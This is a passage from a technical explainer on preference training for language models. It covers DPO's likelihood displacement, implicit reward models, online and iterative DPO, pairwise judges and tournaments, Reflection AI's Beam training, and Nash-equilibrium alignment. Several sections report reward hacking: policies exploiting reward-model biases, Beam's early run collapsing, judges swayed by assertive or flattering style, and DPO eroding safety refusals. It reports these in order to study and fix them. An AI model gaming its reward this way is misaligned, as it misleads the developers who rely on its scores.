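A second experiment shows how this can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two answers to each unsafe prompt, labeled refusals as better than compliance, and trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. Both models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

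In ordinary chat training the effect seems mostly harmless, since many developers have used DPO successfully. It is riskier for tasks with few correct answers, because most of the responses that could gain probability are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on math and reasoning.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the derivation. They prove that the same DPO loss also follows from another objective that penalises movement only on the answers in the dataset. Under that objective, if some answer outside the dataset scores at least as well as those in it, the optimal policy cuts the probability of every answer in the dataset, including the preferred ones, to at most 37% of its reference value. The proof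 shows that the loss cannot rule out such a policy, but not that training will find one.

### Repairing the loss or the data

The simplest fix is to add a term that rewards the policy for making the chosen answer more likely. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, this prevented the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more than the added term did, and keeping up to 15% had a similar effect. DPO on a more varied set of answers, written by many models and labeled by people, also avoided the problem.

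Both repairs have drawbacks. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), plain DPO scored 9.37 and 16.77 on two measures of alignment, while DPO with an added likelihood term scored only 4.25 and 8.45. Preventing displacement therefore doesn't necessarily improve the model, at least on general tasks where displacement may have done little harm. The paper also argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method keeps them but changes how the model learns from them, and it scored higher than the other repairs. Filtering out 95% of the data makes sense when most pairs compare one refusal with another, but would be harder to justify for a varied dataset.

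Pipano and colleagues instead replace the KL divergence in the derivation with a measure that does not favour lowering the probabilities of answers in the data. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, resembles DPO's, except that each answer has its own β, which grows as the answer becomes less likely. In the worked example, if the preferred answer's probability stayed the same, the rejected answer's log-probability would have to fall by only about 1.6 to bring the loss to 0.37, compared with 8 under DPO. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

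KTO computes its loss on each answer separately, so for a fixed reference point, the loss increases when a desirable answer becomes less likely. That should make displacement less of a problem, but Razin and colleagues left open whether it does.

### The policy as a reward model

A policy trained with DPO can also rank new answers by their implicit reward, but earlier studies found that it usually does so less accurately than an explicit reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain this gap, which is puzzling because developers can train both models from the same language model, with the same data and loss.

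An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This contradicts one popular explanation, that the model must also learn the harder task of writing them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Correct routes are much easier to check than to find. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model (98.0%), yet it could not generate a single correct route. This is possible because an implicit reward measures the change in an answer's probability relative to the reference model, so a policy can make correct answers many times more likely and still almost never give them.

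Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. An explicit reward model scores its internal representation of the whole answer, and paraphrases tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward is a sum over particular words, so raising it for one answer may not raise it for a paraphrase and can even lower it. In a controlled test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement over disagreement, using four hand-written versions of each. Both were 100% accurate on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit ones fell to about 2%, so they almost always preferred the wrong answer.

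The gap was smaller on realistic data, and sometimes reversed. These accuracies are averages over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
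| Math | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math answers from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is an exception, which Razin and colleagues do not explain. "Poorer reward model" is therefore accurate for new wordings of familiar material, but not for every unfamiliar subject. Explicit models also separated answers by wider margins. According to the same group's work on reward variance, this should help reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues suggest that dependence on exact wording may also be one reason why policies trained with DPO sometimes do worse than those trained with RLHF.

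### Fresh answers, and the return of the reward model

Ordinary DPO does not train on fresh answers from the current policy. Its training pairs often come from an older or different model, and they become less representative as the policy changes. According to Raheja and Pochhi's summary, the main theorem of *The Importance of Online Data* is that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need data covering the answers of every policy they might reach to guarantee the best policy, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the best policy's answers. That paper also proposes a hybrid that keeps DPO's loss on collected pairs but measures the KL penalty on fresh answers from the policy, so the penalty also applies to answers missing from the data.

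Online DPO replaces the pairs as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the procedure:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Mark the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
4. Update the policy with the DPO loss on these pairs.
5. Repeat with new answers.

Iterative DPO does the same in larger batches. The policy writes answers to many prompts, trains on the resulting pairs, and only then writes the next batch. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that much of what researchers call online DPO is batched this way. Both versions use computation to write answers and bring back the reward model that DPO was designed to remove. They still avoid PPO's second network for estimating the expected reward.

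Iterative methods, which train on fresh answers, generally outperform offline DPO on academic benchmarks. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found in controlled experiments that the explicit preference model is a key factor in this advantage. Zhang then trained such a model and used its predicted probabilities to train the policy offline, which matched iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. This fits the accuracy figures above, which show that an explicit model usually judges new wordings better than the policy's implicit reward does. The model's probabilities also contain more information than a bare choice between two answers.

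Training on fresh answers can even make results worse. *CroCo* (2026), which trains models in several languages on their own answers, compared offline and online DPO using the same reward model. Offline DPO rose about 0.6 above the baseline within 200 steps and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied more. The paper's explanation is that the policy can keep finding and exploiting the reward model's biases during online training, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once, to label the data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which uses a weaker language model to label pairs, similarly warns that its method may do worse online unless developers keep updating the reward model as the policy changes.

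These findings are consistent if fresh answers help only when their labels are accurate. The answers in each pair must also differ enough. In the refusal experiment, each model was trained on pairs of its own answers, which caused displacement because most pairs compared one refusal with another. Pairing the best and worst of many samples should widen the contrast, but a policy that nearly always refuses will still produce mostly refusals.

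A pairwise judge could supply the labels in this loop instead of a model that scores answers one at a time. With the IPO loss, the procedure then becomes self-play towards a Nash equilibrium.

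## What is gained and lost when a model compares two answers instead of scoring each?

A model that reads two answers together can use details that matter only by contrast. In the example about tides, it is easier to notice that the short answer leaves out the sun when the other answer includes it. But differences that should not matter, such as a more confident tone, can also affect the model's choice. Comparing usually takes more computation than scoring, because a group of answers contains many more pairs than answers.

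### Classifiers that read both answers

The simplest pairwise preference model is a classifier. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) joins the prompt and both answers into one text and runs a language model over it. An added output layer turns the result into a number, p(x, y₁, y₂), and σ(p) is the probability that the first answer wins. The training loss is −log σ(p(x, y_w, y_l)), which is the reward-model loss with p in place of the difference between two scores. Because p doesn't have to be a difference between scores, the classifier can represent cyclic preferences.

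A classifier can also learn to favour whichever answer comes first. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues train on every pair twice, swapping the answers and reversing the label the second time.

A reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which makes it hard to define how uncertain a score is. A pairwise classifier's output has no such constant, so Xu and colleagues estimate its uncertainty from how unlike the training data a pair is. They send only the uncertain pairs to a slower judge that reasons before choosing. For the same number of calls to that judge, this predicted preferences more accurately than sending pairs at random. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test in which style is misleading, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly 78.9% of the time, while a leading scalar reward model did so 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The two models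 also differ in size and in whether they reason, so the gap does not show that comparing is better than scoring.

### Answers as points on a circle

A classifier has to run again for every pair. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), reads each answer once, as a reward model does, but returns a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. A simple formula then compares any two vectors. In the smallest version, each answer is a point on a circle at some angle θ, and the preference score is

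s(y₁ over y₂) = sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

As before, σ turns the score into a probability. If answer A is at 240°, B at 120° and C at 0°, each answer is 120° ahead of the next one round the circle. The score for each of these pairs is the sine of 120°, or 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Longer vectors can represent any table of preference scores for a given number of answers. The paper's trained models learned cycles of three, four and five answers.

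No fourth answer on the circle can beat all of A, B and C, because an answer beats only those less than 180° behind it, and these three are too spread out to fit in half a circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that longer vectors reduce this problem but don't remove it, because for any fixed length there is some cycle for which no other answer can beat every member. This could matter in practice, because three flawed answers may form a cycle while a fourth is plainly better than all of them.

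Their own model adds an ordinary score to the vector comparison:

s(y₁ over y₂) = r(y₁) − r(y₂) + cyclic term

If the cyclic term never exceeds 1, an answer whose score is 3 points above the others beats each of them at least 88% of the time, whatever cycle they form. On artificial data with a three-way cycle and one dominant answer, the hybrid learned faster than the General Preference Model and ended up more accurate. The gains were much smaller on RewardBench 2, a test built mainly on picking the best of four answers:

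| Preference model | Accuracy with Gemma-2B | Accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model (better of two sizes) | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid (better of two sizes) | 57.63% | 70.95% |

Differences of about a point may be partly chance. In one version of the hybrid, removing a constraint required by the theory raised accuracy by 0.58 points. The separation into two parts was also imperfect, because the theory requires the vectors to average to zero and in a trained model they did not. The cyclic part may therefore have learned some of the ordinary ranking too.

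### Judges that reason before choosing

A generative judge writes out its reasoning and then names the better answer. Developers can prompt an existing language model to do this, or train one. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained judges to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, so training required no examples of good reasoning. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking's 81.6%.

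A verdict counts as correct in these figures only if the judge picks the right paper in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first paper would score zero. An untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 5.3%. Independent coin tosses would score 25%, so the order of the papers probably decided many of the model's verdicts.

Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to reward a second model for proposing research ideas. They argue that there is no objective scale for scoring a single idea, and that comparing two is more natural. But papers get cited for fashionable topics as well as for good ideas, so a judge trained on citations will probably favor fashionable topics too.

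### Turning verdicts into rewards

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, and a comparison gives one for each pair. For GRPO and similar methods the conversion is easy, because they use only an answer's lead over the rest of its group. Xu and colleagues write this lead as an average of differences:

advantage of answer i = average over the other answers j of [r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ)]

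In the earlier group with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 5, the last answer leads the others by 4, 3 and 3, so its advantage is the average of these, 3.33. A pairwise model can supply these differences without scoring each answer. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the General Preference Model to compute several tables of pairwise scores for each group, then computes a separate set of advantages from each table.

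Many judges only pick the better of two answers, so developers often use each answer's win rate within its group as the reward, which is a form of self-play. If Bradley–Terry holds, the same four answers have expected win rates of 19%, 43%, 43% and 96%. Raising the last answer's score from 5 to 50 would lift its win rate only to 100%, so one inflated score can't dominate the group. But the average win rate in a group is always 50%, however good the answers are, so developers can't tell from the reward whether the policy is improving during training.

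Comparing every answer with a fixed anchor answer avoids that problem, because the policy's win rate against the anchor can rise. It also needs far fewer comparisons. However, two answers that both clearly beat the anchor may get the same verdict even if one is better.

### What 16 answers cost

Judging each of the 120 pairs in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first position, doubles the number of calls:

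| Reward | Judgements for 16 answers | Calls if the judge sees both orders |
|---|---|---|
| A score for each answer | 16 | – |
| Comparison with an outside anchor | 16 | 32 |
| Every pair | 120 | 240 |
| One knockout tournament | 15 | 30 |
| Knockout with a seeding round | 30 | 60 |

The General Preference Model and its hybrid successor avoid this growth. They run the language model 16 times, then compare the resulting vectors with arithmetic that takes little compute. A classifier must run once for every pair, and a generative judge must also write out its reasoning each time.

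The judge also has to read more text to compare two answers than to score one. In *ArenaFlow*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens their judge used on eight groups of 16 answers. Comparing every pair instead of scoring each answer raised the number of calls 7.5-fold, from 128 to 960, and the number of tokens 13-fold, from 0.29 million to 3.87 million.

### Knockout tournaments

Tournaments save judge calls by skipping most of the pairs. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one to train agents that plan trips and write research reports with search tools. They had found that as an agent improves, its attempts become more alike and their scores cluster, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9. The judge's repeated scores for the same attempt varied about as much as its scores for different attempts. GRPO then divides by the group's small standard deviation, which magnifies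 the noise.

With a group of 16, their method works as follows:

1. The agent makes one attempt by always choosing its most likely next token, and 15 more by random sampling.
2. The judge compares each of the 15 with the first attempt, which gives a provisional ranking.
3. A knockout follows, in which the top-ranked attempt meets the bottom-ranked one, and so on. The ranking keeps the strongest attempts from eliminating each other early.
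4. The final order depends on how far each attempt got, with average scores breaking ties.
5. Rewards fall in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last.

This takes 15 comparisons for the ranking and 15 for the knockout. The judge sees each pair in both orders and reads the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as its final answer.

Zhang and colleagues chose this format after training a Qwen3-8B model with several alternatives, using groups of eight attempts, and measuring how often its travel plans beat a set of baseline plans. Comparing every pair gave a win rate of 32.9%, and the seeded knockout gave 32.5% with half as many comparisons. Using only the first attempt as an anchor gave 27.8%. An unseeded knockout that allowed each attempt one defeat gave 30.2%, so the seeding appears to be worthwhile.

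Larger groups helped further. These results are for the same travel test with groups of 16, and the two middle rows come from the later *ArenaFlow* experiments:

| Reward used in training | What the judge read | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning on examples only) | – | 16.4% |
| A score for each answer | Final answer | 16.4% |
| Comparison with a random reference answer | Final answer | 25.8% |
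| Every pair | Final answer | 32.2% |
| Seeded knockout | Reasoning, tool use and final answer | 41.8% |

The step from 16.4% to 32.2% is the clearest evidence that comparing answers helps, because the judge read only final answers in both cases. In the last step the judge also read more, so the effect of the tournament can't be separated from that of the extra reading. The test used pairwise judgements, and one of its two judges had also provided the training rewards, which probably favours methods trained on comparisons. On writing tasks where judges scored each text separately, Zhang and colleagues found that the tournament averaged 80.3 points and ordinary scoring 73.6, so the advantage doesn't depend entirely on a pairwise test.

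Ranking does not solve the noise problem by itself. In a group of 16, the top-ranked answer always gets a standardised advantage of about 1.63 and the bottom-ranked answer gets about −1.63, even if all the answers are equally good. If the verdicts are just noise, the rewards will be noise too. The method helps only when comparisons rank the answers more accurately than scores do.

Besides picking a winner, the judge in ArenaFlow identifies the steps that decided each comparison and describes strategies worth reusing. This raised the win rate from 35.9% to 55.4%, while judge calls grew only from 240 to 248. Both models skipped the initial fine-tuning, so the tournament's figure is lower here than in the table.

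Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, drop the seeding and repeat the knockout instead. They shuffle eight answers, pair them off and give each winner a point. Winners continue until one remains, and the points from several tournaments add up to the reward. Each tournament takes 7 calls, so three take 21, compared with 28 for every pair. These are the results for research reports after one pass through the training data:

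| Reward | Calls per prompt | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 hours | 38.98 |
| Every pair | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.25 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.40 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 hours | 51.01 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.28 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.33 |

Comparing did better than scoring here, but the differences among tournaments are hard to trust. Each result comes from a single training run, and a fourth tournament should make the ranking more reliable, not less. After a second pass, the model with three tournaments fell to 47.81, while the one with four rose to 55.04. The best scoring method, which normalises each criterion separately, had by then slightly overtaken comparing every pair, by 50.71 to 50.57. The same Qwen model was the judge in both training and testing.

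Neither paper tests scoring with as many model calls as pairwise comparison. The scoring baselines used one call per answer, while comparing every pair of 16 answers takes 120 calls. With that many calls, a developer could score each answer seven times and average the results, which would remove much of the random noise.

### How Reflection trained Beam to be helpful

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pairwise judging in the training of Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Beam's developers used comparisons with an anchor to improve its replies in open-ended conversation.

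The developers started from human judgements. Every two weeks, annotators compared answers from recent versions of the model with anchor answers on 200 to 300 prompts. They also rated each answer from 1 to 5 on nine attributes: safety, correctness, constraint following, intent understanding, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. Five people labeled each pair, and the developers averaged the judgements of the three who agreed most closely.

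A single underlying "quality" factor correlated at 0.95 with overall preference, which Reflection AI notes is consistent with Bradley–Terry. So the case for comparisons here did not depend on preference cycles. But the importance of individual attributes changed. Coverage mattered most when the model was weak, and focus mattered more as it improved. A judge calibrated once on early answers would have kept rewarding coverage.

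For training, the developers collected public prompts asking for general knowledge or advice and gave each one a fixed anchor. Several models wrote candidate anchors, and the developers kept the first, in a set order of priority, that passed checks for factual accuracy and up-to-date information. They dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate passed. Stronger anchors made the task harder. The policy already beat the easiest anchors when training began, and by the end it had surpassed those from mid-sized models.

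A generative reward model then compared each of the policy's answers with the anchor, using the nine attributes as its rubric. It gave one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which the developers mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1 and used as the reward in GRPO. They also subtracted a length penalty, because the reward model was biased towards longer answers.

Two alternatives did worse. When the judge scored answers one at a time, the scores in each group covered only about a quarter of the available range. When the developers took the reward from the judge's logits (the raw numbers behind its choice), it was often close to the maximum even if the answers were nearly equal. A likely reason is that logits measure the judge's confidence, while the five verdicts measure how much better one answer is. A strong judge can be almost certain that one answer is better even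 when the difference is small.

The developers dealt with position bias by fixing whether the policy's answer or the anchor came first for each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a constant bonus for one position cancels out and no second call is needed. If the bonus pushes several answers into the top verdict, the differences between them disappear and the cancellation is incomplete.

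In the first version of this recipe, the policy's rating on an internal test peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. In a second version, with stronger judges and anchors, ratings levelled off early. After the developers fixed the remaining exploits, ratings rose throughout training. One fix was needed because other tasks had required the policy to question a simulated user, and it had begun asking needless questions in ordinary conversation. The developers added two graders that cut the reward for unnecessary content and for withholding an answer.

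The internal test predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, a rival open-weight model, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. The close match is good evidence that the final model improved by human standards and not just by the judge's. It does not show how much of the gain came from comparing answers instead of scoring each one.

### Distracting features

The main evidence against comparisons comes from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* by Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025). They asked four open-weight judges, from the Llama and Qwen families, which of two answers was better. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two directly, but only 9% when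 it scored each separately. Judges with 70 billion parameters or more were about as easy to sway as those with 3 billion.

In a second test, answers had to follow three formatting instructions that a program could check. When both answers followed all three, judges who scored each answer separately gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. When the judges compared the answers directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties, and they tended to choose the answer with the distracting style.

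Separate scores can resist distraction and still register real errors, at least ones as clear as a missed instruction. In the same test, Tripathi and colleagues made some answers break one, two or three of the instructions and also sound more assertive. Separate scoring still identified the better answer reliably, while direct comparison became much less accurate, especially when only one or two instructions were broken. The test does not cover the subtle differences in quality for which Zhang and colleagues and Reflection AI found scores too compressed, so separate scores may still resist distraction partly because they are too coarse to register small differences.

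The judges in these experiments gave their verdicts without reasoning first. Judges that check each criterion before choosing may resist distraction better, and Tripathi and colleagues suggest trying them next. Their results apply more to quick, untrained judges than to calibrated ones like Reflection's, although Reflection's early run suggests that a trained policy can find weaknesses in calibrated judges too.

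The two bodies of evidence concern different kinds of error. The main problem Zhang and colleagues found with scores is random noise, which averages out over many answers. A preference for assertive answers is consistent, so the policy can learn to exploit it. For a single evaluation, the less noisy method may be better even if it is somewhat biased, but in a long training run the bias is more dangerous than the noise.

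### Position bias affects scores too

A judge that scores one answer at a time can still show position bias when it chooses the score from a rubric, even though there is no second answer to swap. A five-point rubric lists five descriptions, and the judge may favour those near the top or bottom of the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested this by shuffling the list so that every score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would then pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 28% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

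Reordering the rubric alone changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over several random orders reduces the problem. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did. Scoring 16 answers with three orders would take 48 calls instead of 16, which is more than a seeded knockout needs if the judge sees each pair once.

### When to compare and when to score

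Comparisons are most useful when the answers are all fairly good and differ only slightly, as with travel plans written by a capable agent. They also suit tasks with no natural scale, such as proposing research ideas, where a judge would have to make up what a score of 7 means.

Win rates and tournament ranks work badly when every answer is poor, because one answer always comes first. If all 16 answers to a medical question recommend a dangerous dose, one still wins the tournament, and training makes the model more likely to give it. GRPO has the same weakness whenever scores differ, but if a scoring judge gives every answer zero, there is no update. Comparing each answer with a sound anchor can also result in no update, if all 16 get the lowest verdict.

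Comparisons are also risky when the answers are equally good in substance and differ mainly in style. Judges rarely declare a tie, so the model is rewarded for style. Allowing ties, penalising length and grading known bad habits separately all help, but developers have to know which habits to look for.

A training run can use both methods. Reflection AI used comparisons for open-ended helpfulness and absolute standards where it had them. For short factual questions, a judge checked Beam's answer against a known correct one and gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. A comparison between two wrong answers would have rewarded the more convincing one.

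## What does it mean to train towards a Nash equilibrium?

If preferences form a cycle, a policy trained to beat one anchor may lose badly to a different answer. The game-theoretic approach avoids choosing an opponent by looking for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time.

### The preference game

Two players each choose a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and the first player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first policy's answer:

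P(π beats π′) = average of P(y beats y′ | x), with x a random prompt, y drawn from π and y′ from π′

The second player's payoff is 1 minus the first player's. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could increase its payoff by switching policy while the other player's policy stays the same.

Rock-paper-scissors is a game of this kind. Each move loses to another, but nobody can expect to win more than half the time (counting a draw as half a win) against a player who picks each move at random with probability one third. A language model also samples its answers at random, so a single policy can play such a mix.

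Munos and colleagues use John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem to show that an equilibrium exists. Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee against every opponent. The rules treat both players alike, so the second player can also guarantee v. The theorem implies that the two guarantees add up to 1, so v is 1/2. A policy that achieves this guarantee wins at least half its comparisons against any rival. If both players use it, neither can do better by switching, so a symmetric equilibrium exists.

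The guarantee also holds for each prompt separately, provided the players can choose any policy. If a rival could win more than half the time on one prompt, it could copy the Nash policy on the others and win more than half overall.

If there is a Condorcet winner, always giving that answer is an equilibrium, because no other answer beats it more than half the time. The policy has to mix answers only when every answer loses to some other answer, and even then it can leave some out. In a four-option example from Swamy and colleagues, three options form a cycle, and the equilibrium policy gives each of them a third of the time and never gives the fourth. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that the solution is also called a von Neumann winner or, in voting theory, a maximal lottery.

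The duality gap is a common measure of how far a policy is from equilibrium. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the best payoff any rival can get against the policy minus the worst payoff the policy can get against any rival. If the strongest rival wins 60% of comparisons, the policy wins the other 40%, and the gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At equilibrium the gap is zero. It is hard to measure for a real language model because finding the strongest rival is itself a training problem.

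The game can also cover agents that act over many steps. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) compare the situations that two agents encounter and the actions they take, on average over time. They prove that, under standard conditions, some optimal policy depends only on the present situation.

### Adding the KL penalty

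In practice, each player also pays for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

The two players' payoffs still add up to 1, and Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The KL penalty makes it unique. Suppose two different policies, π₁ and π₂, were both equilibria. Each guarantees a payoff of at least 1/2, so they score exactly 1/2 against each other. Against π₂, an equal blend of the two policies has a win rate equal to the average of their win rates, but its KL penalty is lower than the average of their penalties. The blend therefore scores more than 1/2 against π₂, which is impossible if π₂ is an equilibrium.

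The equilibrium policy satisfies

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(P(y beats π* | x)/β)

This is the formula for the optimal policy in RLHF, with an answer's win rate against π* in place of its score. IPO has the same formula with a fixed opponent. Here π* appears on both sides of the equation, so developers have to approach it step by step. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) proves that a similar equation, also with a single symmetric solution, holds for risk-averse players, who do not simply maximise their average win rate.

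With the penalty, the equilibrium policy is no longer guaranteed to win at least half the time against every rival. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. At β = 1, the equilibrium policy gives A 57% of the time, and a rival that always gives A wins 63% of comparisons with it. At β = 0.1, the equilibrium policy gives A 95% of the time, and the same rival wins 51%. The guarantee still holds against any rival that stays at least as close to the reference policy as the equilibrium policy does.

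### Three groups and a cycle

Munos and colleagues use a population of three groups to illustrate how training towards a Nash equilibrium differs from maximising reward. Group 1 always prefers answer B to A, group 2 always prefers A to C, and group 3 always prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs. Group 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two make up 1/3 + ε/2 each.

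When ε is zero, each of these preferences has a majority of 67% to 33%, counting indifferent people as evenly split. B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B. For other values of ε,

- B beats A with probability 2/3 − ε/2
- A beats C with probability 2/3 + ε/4
- C beats B with probability 2/3 + ε/4

In equilibrium, all three answers must win exactly half their comparisons against the mix. Otherwise a rival could give the best of them every time and win more than half. Solving these conditions gives A and B a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each, and C a probability of 1/3 − ε. A reward model trained on all pairs equally gives A a slightly higher score than the others when ε is positive, and B when ε is negative:

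| ε | Size of group 1 | Nash policy | Policy with the highest average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 30.3% | A 34.8%, B 34.8%, C 30.3% | Always A |
| 0 | 33.3% | A, B and C 33.3% each | Any (all scores are equal) |
| −0.03 | 36.3% | A 31.8%, B 31.8%, C 36.3% | Always B |

A small change in the population makes the reward maximiser switch completely from one answer to another, while the Nash policy barely changes. Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy's mix of answers also reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a single answer.

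The KL penalty, which the table leaves out, makes the contrast less sharp in practice. With ε at 0.03, β at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, reward training would give A 44% of the time, C 32% and B 24%. That is still more lopsided than the Nash mix, but far from always giving A.

The Nash policy can also switch suddenly when there is no cycle. It always gives A if 51% of people prefer A to B, but always gives B if that share falls to 49%. Swamy and colleagues criticise reward models because a tiny error can make them score one of two equally popular answers higher, which leaves half the population unsatisfied. Without a penalty, the Nash policy is just as sensitive to such an error.

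The Nash policy also doesn't give each answer in proportion to the size of the group that favours it. Group 1 is the only group that favours B, but when it shrinks, the policy gives B more often and C less often. The change narrows B's lead over A, so A would beat an even mix. The equilibrium removes that advantage by giving less weight to C, which A beats.

### When the highest average score loses

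If a single score explains people's choices and the policy can be anything, the same policy achieves both goals. The highest-scoring answer has at least an even chance of beating any alternative, and it does better than other answers against any given opponent. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that under Bradley–Terry the same policy maximises the win rate against every possible opponent.

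With a KL penalty the agreement is only approximate, because reward training uses scores and the game uses win rates. When scores are close, the win rate changes by about 25 percentage points per point of score, so β must be about a quarter as large in the game for the penalty to have a similar effect. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 2, reward training at β = 1 produced probabilities of 40%, 39% and 21%, while the game at β = 0.25 gives 45%, 38% and 17%.

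The goals can conflict when the choice of policies is limited. The margin was tiny in the earlier example from Munos and colleagues, but it can be larger. For example, a developer might have to choose between policy A, which always gives an answer that scores 0, and policy B, which gives an answer that scores 3 with probability 0.6 and one that scores −6 otherwise. A has the higher average score (0 against −0.6), but B wins 57% of comparisons, because its good answers are more common and win 95% of the time. A developer who could train freely would choose a policy that always gives the answer that scores 3, and the conflict would disappear. Language models fall between these two cases, since one network produces every answer and changing one probability affects others.

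Average score seems the better guide if the answer at −6 is dangerous medical advice, because a win rate counts a disastrous loss the same as any other loss. But comparisons reveal little about how bad a very bad answer is. Against an answer that scores 0, an answer at −6 wins 0.2% of the time and one at −4 wins 1.8%, so it takes many comparisons to tell them apart.

Limited choice can even produce a cycle among policies when the answers have a strict order. Munos and colleagues give an example based on a classic puzzle about dice. Each answer has a quality from 1 to 9, and the higher-quality answer always wins. One policy picks at random from answers of quality 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and another from 3, 5 and 7. The 2-4-9 policy beats the 1-6-8 policy, which beats the 3-5-7 policy, which beats the 2-4-9 policy, each time in five of nine pairings. All three policies have an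 average quality of 5.

According to *Preference learning made easy*, the two goals differ in how they count wins. Average score counts them in log-odds under Bradley–Terry, while the game counts them in plain probabilities. The paper proves that any evaluation meeting two basic consistency conditions must average some increasing function of the preference probabilities, but the conditions do not determine which function. It also questions whether plain probability should be the default, because aligning a model with preferences is not inherently a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

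### Is a worst-case opponent too pessimistic?

Koriyama and Liang (2026) argue in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that the Nash policy may not be the right goal for fine-tuning a model, because it is chosen to do well against the worst possible opponent, and people who use a chatbot are not trying to beat it.

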